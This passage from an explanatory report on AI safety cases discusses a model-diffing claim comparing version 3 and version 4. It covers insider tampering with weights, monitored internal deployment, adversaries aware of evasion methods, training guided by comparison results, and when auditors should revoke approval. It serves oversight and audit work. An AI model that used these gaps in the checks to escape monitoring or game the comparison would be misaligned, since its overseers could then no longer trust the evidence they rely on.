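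To address the objection about insiders, the developer can restrict who is able to change the weights, have separate staff keep the reference model, and repeat the final stages of training to look for changes that the records don't explain. Running more of the same trials won't answer the objection. These measures belong in a separate branch of the safety case with its own evidence. If that branch is weak, the developer should say so in the main claim, not just among the assumptions.

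The value of a limited claim also depends on the decision it has to support. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to internal use and then to the public. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and security because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. The sample claim might reasonably help support a decision to let employees use version 4 under close monitoring, but it would be a poor basis for removing the monitoring.

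The developer should also write down what would make it withdraw the claim. It would have to withdraw the claim immediately if version 4 were trained further, if someone found a flaw in version 3, or if evidence emerged that somebody had used the comparison results to guide training. A newly published evasion method would make unaware adversaries rarer, but the statement about them would still be true. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds after deployment and revoke approval when new evidence invalidates it. To check a claim based on model diffing, auditors would need access to the stored reference model, the training records and the trial models, so the developer has to keep all of them for as long as version 4 is in use.
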